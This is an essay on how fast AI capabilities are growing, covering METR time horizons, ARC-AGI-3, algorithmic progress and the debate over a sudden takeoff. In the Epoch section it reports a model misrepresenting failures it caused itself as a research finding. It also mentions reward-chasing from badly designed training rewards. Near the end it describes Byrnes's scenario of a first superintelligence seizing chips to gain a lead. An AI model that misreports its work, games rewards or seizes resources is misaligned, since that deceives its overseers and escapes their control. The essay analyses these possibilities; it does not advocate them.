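Here α reflects the model's overall ability, and β reflects how quickly it does worse as tasks get longer. The horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, so log₂ t = α / β. If α / β is 7 and t is in minutes, the horizon is 2^7 = 128 minutes.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. It is often mistaken for the length of time an AI can work on its own, but agents usually finish much faster than people do. The human times come from people new to the project, so an eight-hour horizon is closer to a day's work for a new freelancer than for an experienced employee. A thousand separate one-hour problems also don't add up to a thousand-hour task.

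Demanding more reliability shortens the horizon a lot. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests that the tasks agents complete 80 percent of the time are about a quarter as long as those they complete half the time. If an agent had the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task, the ratio would be about a third. On that simple assumption, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50 percent reliability would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes.

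| Model | Release | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first four rows come from METR's revised January estimates (METR, 2026), and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were no longer reliable because the best models could do nearly all of its tasks.

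A new set of harder tasks followed in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. Kwa and colleagues had originally found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, or about 3.3-fold growth a year, though they suspected that growth had sped up in 2024.

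### A bend, a break or different tasks

The faster doubling has three possible explanations. The growth rate may have changed, which would be a bend in the trend. The level may have jumped, which would be a break. Or METR's newer tasks may produce a different estimate from its older ones.

The choice of tasks has some effect on the measured trend. When METR expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It also had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

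Human time is also an uneven measure of how hard tasks are for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

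This casts some doubt on the apparent speed-up of 2024. On METR's revised tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024 had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour nine months later. Much of that increase was in the easy range. Growth since early 2025 has also been fast, but it has all been above 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian find that the scale works well. The horizon doubled about every 3.7 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5.

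Errors in the human timings affect the horizons more than the trend. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for them might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, but could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60 percent. At the current pace, a 30 percent cut amounts to about two months of progress. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, varied the treatment of the human timings in several ways. The horizons changed by as much as a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that has not been tested.

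Other data also fit a gradual change in the growth rate better than a sudden jump. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. He saw no very large jumps, even though developers had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and trained several models much bigger than GPT-4. After the January revision, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute, but it had not slowed by November 2026.

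The acceleration may be limited to fewer kinds of tasks than METR's figures suggest. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. It found none on WeirdML V2, a test that recent training has not focused on, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

All this has put AI roughly a year ahead of the old trend. If the one-hour horizon of February 2025 had kept doubling every seven months, it would have reached about 8 hours by November 2026, and it would have taken about another year to reach the 27 hours actually measured. The two sets of tasks differ, so the true lead could be several months longer or shorter, but a moderate discontinuity would need a lead of ten years.

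### The jump on ARC-AGI-3

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 looks much more like a break in the trend. The benchmark is a set of small, unfamiliar games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then win without wasting moves. Humans can solve all of the games. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the best model scored 0.50 percent when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026. Two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

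Then scores rose quickly. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent, about four times the previous record. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3 percent in November, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

These scores are all from the standard setup, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent on that setup, depending on how much reasoning it did. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also describes an adapted setup that keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on the adapted setup and never fell below 96 percent at any level of reasoning. A large part of the gap between a mediocre score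 and a near-perfect one therefore came from the software around the model.

ARC Prize called the result a "step-function change" in the capabilities of frontier models. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 38.3 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in a setup that OpenAI chose to suit it. The improvement is small on Epoch AI's broader index, which uses the stitching method of Ho and colleagues. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162.

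The stitching formula shows how unusual the jump was. At the rate since April 2024, the frontier would gain about 0.3 units between March and September. For scores on ARC-AGI-3 to rise from 0.5 to 62.7 percent with that gain, its α would have to be about 19, almost five times as steep as in the example above. One explanation is that its games are about equally hard for AI, so models that can solve one can soon solve most of them. Another is that the skill it tests improved much faster than other skills.

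ARC Prize's observations support both explanations. Its staff had expected models to need many more moves than people even after they learned to win. Instead, once a model had learned how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human on 96 percent of levels. This ability is close to all-or-nothing in each game, and partial credit would not have entirely smoothed out the change in scores. But the benchmark has less than a year of scores, most of them near zero, so there is no earlier trend for estimating how many years of progress a discontinuity represents.

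### Models at work on Epoch AI's own tasks

If the best models had made a leap in general ability, it should also show in ordinary work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how Epoch AI tested this by giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Graders used the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, and a score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to AI.

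*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) summarises the October results, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65 percent. Every piece of work would still have been rejected or sent back for revision. In one research task, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's house style but still produced a cluttered chart.

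Newer models took the test in November, and again none met the employee standard, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent on the office work and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although Astra had just set the record on ARC-AGI-3 and the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's benchmark index.

These results resemble the 20-step task. The average score can rise a long way before AI can take over any of the tasks, and then it may become able to take over several within a short time. AI has already reached that point with a simple chart-making task, which Hong and colleagues dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

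Progress on paid freelance work looks similar, though the scoring is stricter. The Remote Labor Index counts a project only if human judges find the AI's work at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent completed 2.5 percent of projects when the index came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later completed 15.8 percent. That is a sixfold increase, but Claude Fable 5 still fell short on more than four in five projects.

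Models lag most in judgement. METR's November update included a task in which models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Smooth exponential progress on coding tasks is therefore weak evidence of when AI will be able to choose a good research question.

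### Why low forecasts don't show a discontinuity

Todd's October 2026 review scored 18 months of forecasts about AI and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, and the general public missed by the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd himself had predicted a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of the year, and models had reached 94 percent by September.

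Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI compared an earlier set of predictions for 2025 with the results and found that the median forecast was fairly close on most benchmarks. The exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

Forecasts can miss by a lot without any discontinuity in progress, because a discontinuity is a departure from the earlier trend, and people often expect less than that trend implies. Suppose a model has a five-hour horizon in November 2025. By the end of 2026, 13 months later, the horizon would be about 18 hours if it doubled every seven months and about 48 hours if it doubled every four. Both paths are smooth, but someone who forecast the slower one would be wrong by a factor of more than two and a half if progress followed the faster one.

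Benchmarks with a maximum score exaggerate errors of this kind. On a benchmark with α = 4, the difference between 32 and 94 percent is about 0.9 units of capability, or about 15 months of progress at the rate since April 2024. A forecaster who was wrong by 62 percentage points may therefore have predicted the shape of the curve correctly but placed it about 15 months too late.

Cotra's forecast is a useful example because she explained her reasoning. In January 2026 she predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, slightly more than the long-run trend implied. After Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she wrote that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. METR's November figure, on harder tasks, was 27 hours, above her median guess but well within her range of 15 to 40 hours.

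A predictable advance can also be far ahead of the trend. Anyone who had seen the plans for the ship *Great Eastern* could have predicted its size years before the launch, but it was still about 400 years ahead of the trend for ship size.

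## How a new method changes what compute can buy

Better algorithms account for a little over half of the recent growth in AI capability, according to the estimate from combined benchmarks. That category includes everything from a slightly better training schedule or a cleaner collection of web pages to a completely new kind of network. Researchers find small improvements all the time, but a new kind of network may come along once in a decade, so forecasters need to know which type of improvement has been driving progress.

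### Additions and replacements

In the current method, as Genewein and colleagues describe it, developers pre-train a large transformer, fine-tune it (increasingly with reinforcement learning, or RL), and then freeze its parameters. The finished model can reason at length, look things up and use tools, but none of this changes its parameters.

An addition extends this recipe or improves one of its stages, while a paradigm shift replaces a core part, such as the network or the way it learns. For example, Genewein and colleagues suggest networks that communicate in short spikes, as brain cells do, or models that learn by RL from the start. Other methods are harder to classify as an addition or a paradigm shift.

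| Method | What changes | What stays | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Each token uses only part of the network | Transformer, training, frozen parameters | Addition |
| Reasoning training | A large RL stage and longer answers | Transformer, pre-training, frozen parameters | Addition |
| Mamba, a network whose work grows in proportion to text length | The transformer's attention mechanism | Text prediction, frozen parameters | Borderline |
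| Continual learning by updating parameters | The frozen model | Possibly everything else | Borderline |
| RL from the start | Learning by predicting human text | Possibly the network | Paradigm shift |

Genewein and colleagues class Mamba as an evolution of current methods, even though it drops attention, the transformer's defining feature. They use that label for topics that a large research community already studies with frontier-scale models. The label therefore depends partly on fashion, since an idea that counts as a paradigm shift while a few academics pursue it could be relabeled an evolution once the big laboratories join in.

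*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, instead uses a family tree, placing a future system by how recent an ancestor it would share with today's chatbots. The two might share everything up to the reasoning models of 2024, or only deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010. On this view, newness is a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question, and even a system without a transformer could inherit a lot from current AI.

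### Four ways a method can help

A new method can give a one-off saving in compute. For example, a better training procedure might halve the compute needed to reach any given loss, for small and large models alike. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a tenfold saving equals one year of progress, and a twofold saving equals less than four months.

A method can also raise the exponent of the scaling law, so the loss falls faster as compute grows. Suppose an old method has an exponent of 0.05, a new one has 0.06, and they perform equally well at some starting level of compute. After compute grows by a factor of S, the reducible error falls to S^−0.05 of its starting value with the old method and S^−0.06 with the new one. To match the new method, the old one would need S^(0.06/0.05) = S^1.2 times the starting compute, which is S^0.2 times as much as the new method uses.

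| Compute multiplied by | Error left, exponent 0.05 | Error left, exponent 0.06 | Extra compute the old method would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71% | 66% | 4 times |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 44% | 16 times |
| 1,000,000,000 | 35% | 29% | 63 times |

The better exponent provides more benefit than a one-off tenfold reduction in compute only after a 100,000-fold scale-up, which takes about eight years if compute grows fourfold a year. But developers may not have to wait. If the two methods perform equally at 10^20 operations and a laboratory already trains with 10^26, its first full-sized run with the new method gets the sixteenfold gain. That gain equals only about 1.2 years of growth at tenfold a year.

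Small tests can badly underestimate a method whose benefit grows with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers: mixture of experts saves about 10 percent of training compute at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A researcher who had only enough compute for the smaller run might drop the idea.

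Some methods create a new way to use compute. A reasoning model can use a hundred times more compute on a hard question by trying several approaches and checking them, which a model that answers immediately can't do.

Other new methods remove a limit that more compute cannot remove. If the world has only 200 patient records for a rare disease, a bigger data centre won't produce more of them, but a method that learns more from each record would help. This kind of gain has no fixed equivalent in compute, because on some tasks no amount of compute would be enough for the old method.

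### The transformer

Before 2017, most language models were recurrent networks such as the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The transformer lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones, and it processes a whole passage in parallel during training.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small LSTMs and transformers, with at most 29 million parameters, and compared the compute they needed to reach the same loss. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute for an easy target and 29 times less for a harder one. Its advantage therefore grew with scale, as it would if it had a better scaling exponent. The researchers estimate that the advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and, even without later refinements to the transformer, 352-fold at 2023 levels.

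The 352-fold figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so applying the results to recent models means extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude. A naive extrapolation to 10^23 operations in the same review gave a modern transformer an advantage of over 20,000-fold. Researchers have also spent far more time learning how to scale transformers than LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. There is stronger evidence that the advantage grows with scale, which an earlier study of speech models also found.

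*New Paradigms Won't Save You* attributes most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT to scaling up. Part of the 77-fold gain came gradually, as training runs grew. Even if developers had gotten all of it in 2017, it would have equaled about two years of growth in effective compute at tenfold a year, or four years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year. Both are well short of a ten-year discontinuity.

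### Compute-optimal training

The 2022 Chinchilla result changed only how developers divide compute between model size and training text, not the network itself. Small errors in that division grow as compute increases. Under the 2020 rule, a developer with a million times more compute would train a model about 28,000 times larger on only 34 times more text. Under the 2022 rule, both would grow a thousandfold.

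Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase in compute at 2023 levels, and to less than a tenfold increase across most of the range that developers use. This assumes that developers had been following the old rule, which is unclear for many models. Laboratories could benefit almost immediately by applying the new rule to their next training run. The 3.7-fold gain equals about seven months of growth at tenfold per year, so it didn't break the trend.

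Developers have since moved away from the Chinchilla rule because it gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author Han report in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) that companies now train frontier models up to 100 times past the Chinchilla optimum. These models are smaller, so they are cheaper to use in RL and to serve to customers.

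### Reasoning training

Reasoning training created a new way to use compute, because the models it produced could benefit from much more of it at test time. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, shows the gain clearly in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The post compares pre-training loss, which the RL stage doesn't affect, with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

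| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) compares models' scores with their losses. The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5, which had a much better base model but no reasoning training, gained only 10 points. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140.

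To achieve this gain, reasoning models use more compute on every question. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the switch to reasoning was equivalent to about ten times more pre-training compute. By that estimate, the gain is larger than the one from compute-optimal training, although reasoning training was added to the existing recipe without replacing any core part of it.

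The effect of reasoning training also showed up quickly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a speed-up on the combined benchmarks in April 2024 and a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizons that October. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist finds that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that both speed-ups came from large-scale reasoning training, which Anthropic adopted later. Others credit Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help with research. On either account, reasoning training sped up progress but did not produce a jump equal to many years of it.

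### Many small steps or a few large ones

Earlier studies mostly supported the view of Genewein and colleagues that algorithms improve in small steps. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes a 2013 review by Grace, which found that improvements in chess, Go, physics simulations and other fields tended to be incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve over the years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that better algorithms often have the same effect as doubling the available compute every one to two years, though some fields stagnate.

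Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing improvements from a small modern transformer, such as changes to the training procedure and to how the network represents word order, and measuring how much more compute the model then needed. Removing most of the improvements less than doubled the compute required. All of them together, including the move from the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain at small scale, whereas multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7-fold. Improvements partly overlap, so multiplying the results of separate papers exaggerates progress.

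At 2023 compute levels, the reconstructed total gain is about 3,360-fold. The transformer contributed 352-fold (72 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale), compute-optimal training 3.7-fold (16 percent) and everything else 2.6-fold (12 percent). The 2024 study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, about 6.5 times what the reconstruction explains.

A few large advances can produce a smooth efficiency curve. If a method's advantage grows with compute, and compute grows every year, measured efficiency will rise every year even if nobody invents anything new. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer, over which they have a constant twofold advantage.

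*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of this dependence on scale:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes C ten times as large, but raising A further has no effect until T grows. The paper also offers another explanation for the findings of Gundlach and colleagues. Because they were scaling up, researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale. If compute had stopped growing, they might have looked for and found different improvements.

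Better data is the other main candidate. Patel and Han took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. The newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer recipes 3.7 times. These gains overlapped as well, so together they made training about 15 times as efficient over the six years, or 1.57 times per year, rather than the 44 times that multiplying them would give.

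Patel and Han warn that small models may benefit more from clean data than large ones do, because they have little capacity to waste. They also think the main value of better recipes was to keep very large training runs from breaking down, which small experiments can't measure.

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Patel and Han start with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the largest step, the switch to the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. Together the studies suggest that this switch kept helping as compute grew, and that later changes to the network improved efficiency less than better data did.

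Epoch AI guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with a range of 2- to 50-fold. At tenfold a year, the compute needed would have fallen a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two networks are quite similar. Epoch AI thinks better data and methods that work better at larger scale help explain how so large a gain could occur between such similar networks, but isn't sure they fully explain it.

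### Kaplan's account of recent progress

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan wrote in a post that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outside estimates had generally been higher. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply to backslashN's post points out that Anthropic's largest models, such as Fable, could have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models.

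机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, gives the loss figures. Three versions of Claude Sonnet released between June 2024 and February 2025 all had a loss of 0.279. Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, Fable 5.2 reached 0.237, and an internal model from November reached 0.225. Kaplan expects that a company could stay at the frontier without any training run exceeding 10^26 operations.

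This is strong evidence that larger training runs weren't the main source of Anthropic's recent gains, but weaker evidence about compute in general. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. With a better method, the final run may need little compute, even if finding that method took thousands of compute-heavy trials. Much of what is called "algorithmic progress" may also be better data rather than new networks.

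Other estimates point the same way, though none is precise. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for 60 to 80 percent of overall progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose base models predict text equally well. Their capability scores rose about half as fast as those of the best open models (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). So roughly half of the improvement in open models came from outside pre-training, but the comparison doesn't show how much of either half came from compute.

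In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), puts more weight on pre-training, arguing that the many other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's base models on a fixed set of the company's code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. But growth in the capability index didn't speed up as much, according to 机器之心. Capability had also risen in 2024 with little contribution from falling loss, so neither can be used as a measure of the other.

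### Candidates for the next shift

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and worked on AlexNet, expects new ideas to matter more again. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) summarises his view that 2020 to 2025 was an age of scaling and that another age of research would begin in 2026. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion but disclosed little about its work.

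Current models need a lot of preparation, which is part of the case for a new method. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of companies that build RL environments to teach models to use a web browser or Excel. A system that learned as people do would pick up such skills on the job. Patel sees the effort as a sign that nobody is close to such a system.

**Continual learning** would let a model keep learning after its release. The main technical problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages older skills. Genewein and colleagues expect an AGI-level system to overcome it, and they describe large-scale retrieval as another way to give a model a memory that can be updated. Notes and retrieval already provide some of this benefit. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 came from a setup that preserved its earlier reasoning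 without changing its parameters. Good notes can replace memory of a short game, but it is unclear whether they can replace months of practice at a job.

**Learned world models** predict how an environment will respond to an action, so a system can test a plan before acting on it. Google DeepMind has worked on them for years, and its MuZero program learned models of chess and Go and used them to plan. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who thinks large language models are the wrong route to AGI, left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds world models. As in any task with many steps, small prediction errors build up over long plans. If a model were 99 percent accurate at each step and its errors were independent, it would get all 100 steps of a sequence right only 37 percent of the time.

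World models are also hard to classify. Genewein and colleagues mention explicit world models as a possible paradigm shift, but discuss better internal world models as part of how current systems evolve. A language model that gradually develops a usable picture of its surroundings would not require a new paradigm.

**Learning from experience** means learning from the results of one's own actions, with much less reliance on human text. David Silver, who led the AlphaZero project at DeepMind, has founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue it. The leading laboratories already use a limited form by adding RL after pre-training. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, according to 机器之心, and Kaplan warns that a badly designed reward in just one of them can teach a model to chase scores. Using RL in place of pre-training would be a shift in method, and developers would need useful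 rewards for a system that starts with almost no knowledge.

All three approaches aim at least partly at a limit that compute alone may not remove. There is little evidence that anyone has removed it. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (June 2026), Patel argued that models had made little clear progress in learning from fewer examples, and that developers had mostly given them broader and better data. This fits the experiments with Han, in which data improved efficiency more than model recipes did.

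### When a shift might come

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* estimates the wait for the next major advance with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that assumes something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. In its usual form, the chance that the wait ends within t years is t / (T + t). The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the rule gives a 25 percent chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50 percent chance within nine. For an advance as important as deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 percent after about five years and 50 percent after sixteen.

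This is a very rough guide because the estimate depends on which past advance one picks. If the reasoning models of 2024 count as the last comparable advance, the 50 percent point is two years away. The essay suggests that the growing number of AI researchers makes the wait shorter. It also notes that laboratories have little reason to risk a new paradigm while adding compute to the current one still produces results.

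A successful new method would probably spread faster than the transformer did. Laboratories spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT building larger training runs, and the data centres for runs of that size now exist. A laboratory that found a better method in 2030 could train it at full scale almost immediately, provided small tests were promising enough to justify the cost.

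## The dispute over a decisive jump

A laboratory that found a better method might gain a few months on its rivals, or it might leave them permanently behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated this in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a small team could build a system that went from unimpressive to superintelligent within days or weeks, a scenario known as "foom". Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements across the economy, which would keep any one team from getting far ahead. The trading firm Jane Street hosted a live debate between them in 2011 and scheduled a new panel on the question for October 2026, as Patel (2026) notes in *Noam Brown*.

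### The case for a jump

The case for a decisive jump rests on three claims. Current AI lacks some important insight into how intelligence works. A system based on that insight will become superintelligent soon after it first does anything useful. Whoever builds that system first will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who now works on AI safety, defends a version of all three in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He bases his case for a missing insight on the human brain. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units with a similar layout, and Byrnes thinks it runs more or less a single general-purpose learning algorithm. The brain's design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet people with that design invented farming, computers and rockets. Since nobody knows how the cortex works, he concludes that at least one powerful learning method is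 still undiscovered.

This is a good argument that such a method exists. It doesn't show that language models can't reach the same abilities by another route. Byrnes believes they can't, but acknowledges that he doesn't defend this view in the post.

He expects a brain-like method to need very little compute. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch with about 2 × 10^22 operations, or about a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-4.

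He also expects that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two years. *AI 2027*, a scenario that assumes language models keep improving, has millions of person-years of research in the same step. Byrnes attributes the difference to how the systems learn. Language models become useful quickly because they imitate human text, but it is less clear how they go beyond what people already know. A system that learns without imitation has to work everything out for itself. He argues that by the time it can do useful intellectual work, it has already overcome every obstacle that might have kept it from superintelligence. He compares this to AlphaZero, for which reaching the level of a skilled player was the hard part and passing it took little extra work.

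Yudkowsky had a different reason to expect a sudden change. In 2008 he compared AI to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. Every chain reaction died out until each neutron led to slightly more than one further neutron on average, at which point the reaction grew by itself. AI that improves AI could cross a similar threshold. Byrnes thinks this feedback would only shorten a period that was already short.

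The claim about an unbeatable lead is the weakest of the three. If training is that cheap, then by Byrnes's own estimate tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once the method is known. The first system would have to use its advantage before the method spread. Byrnes thinks it could, for instance by seizing chips and using them to seize more. He also doubts that its developers would release earlier versions, because they would need little money and could spend their time improving the system.

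### The case for gradual improvement

Paul Christiano's best-known reply to this kind of scenario is *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). *Takeoff speeds* argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build it first. An AI slightly below superintelligence would already transform the economy and military power. Superintelligence would therefore arrive in a world that earlier systems had greatly changed, and it would face strong competitors.

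Investment strengthens this argument. Companies that spend billions of dollars a year on making AI more capable should already have found most of the large, easy improvements. An easy tenfold gain can stay hidden for much longer in a field that few people work on.

Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could earn enormous profits. But he lists valuable ideas that people could have had years earlier, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the Riemann Hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture still unproved in 2025 despite a $1 million prize. Since he wrote, AI has begun to settle problems of this kind, so decades of human failure are no longer good evidence that an idea will stay hidden. Patel (2026) reports in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry the same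 reward, in 88 hours.

A long comment under *Foom & Doom 1* applies Christiano's argument to brain-like AI. The first working version of a new method would probably be inefficient, so developers would need an enormous amount of compute to get it working. They could also combine it with language models and train it to imitate people, even if brains don't learn that way. The commenter therefore expects someone to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. The comment adds that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but it took years of work to make them as good as they are now.

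The commenter also disputes the AlphaZero analogy. Going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play in Go, a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations of human ability, would take roughly 30 to 300 times the compute. For AI that already matches top people, the commenter expects slower returns, with each tenfold increase in compute adding about 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, the same gain would take about 38,000 times the compute. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the gain would take 1.5 to 2.5 years at the Go rate and more than 4.5 years at the slower rate.

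How long this takes depends on how much compute the first version uses. A laboratory whose first version needs 10^26 operations can't quickly find 300 times more compute, but someone who starts with one gaming card can rent 300 of them the same day. Even 38,000 chips are within reach of a large company. Byrnes's short timetable therefore depends heavily on his guess about compute. The transformer is a poor precedent for that timetable, because its biggest benefits came only as developers scaled it up over several years.

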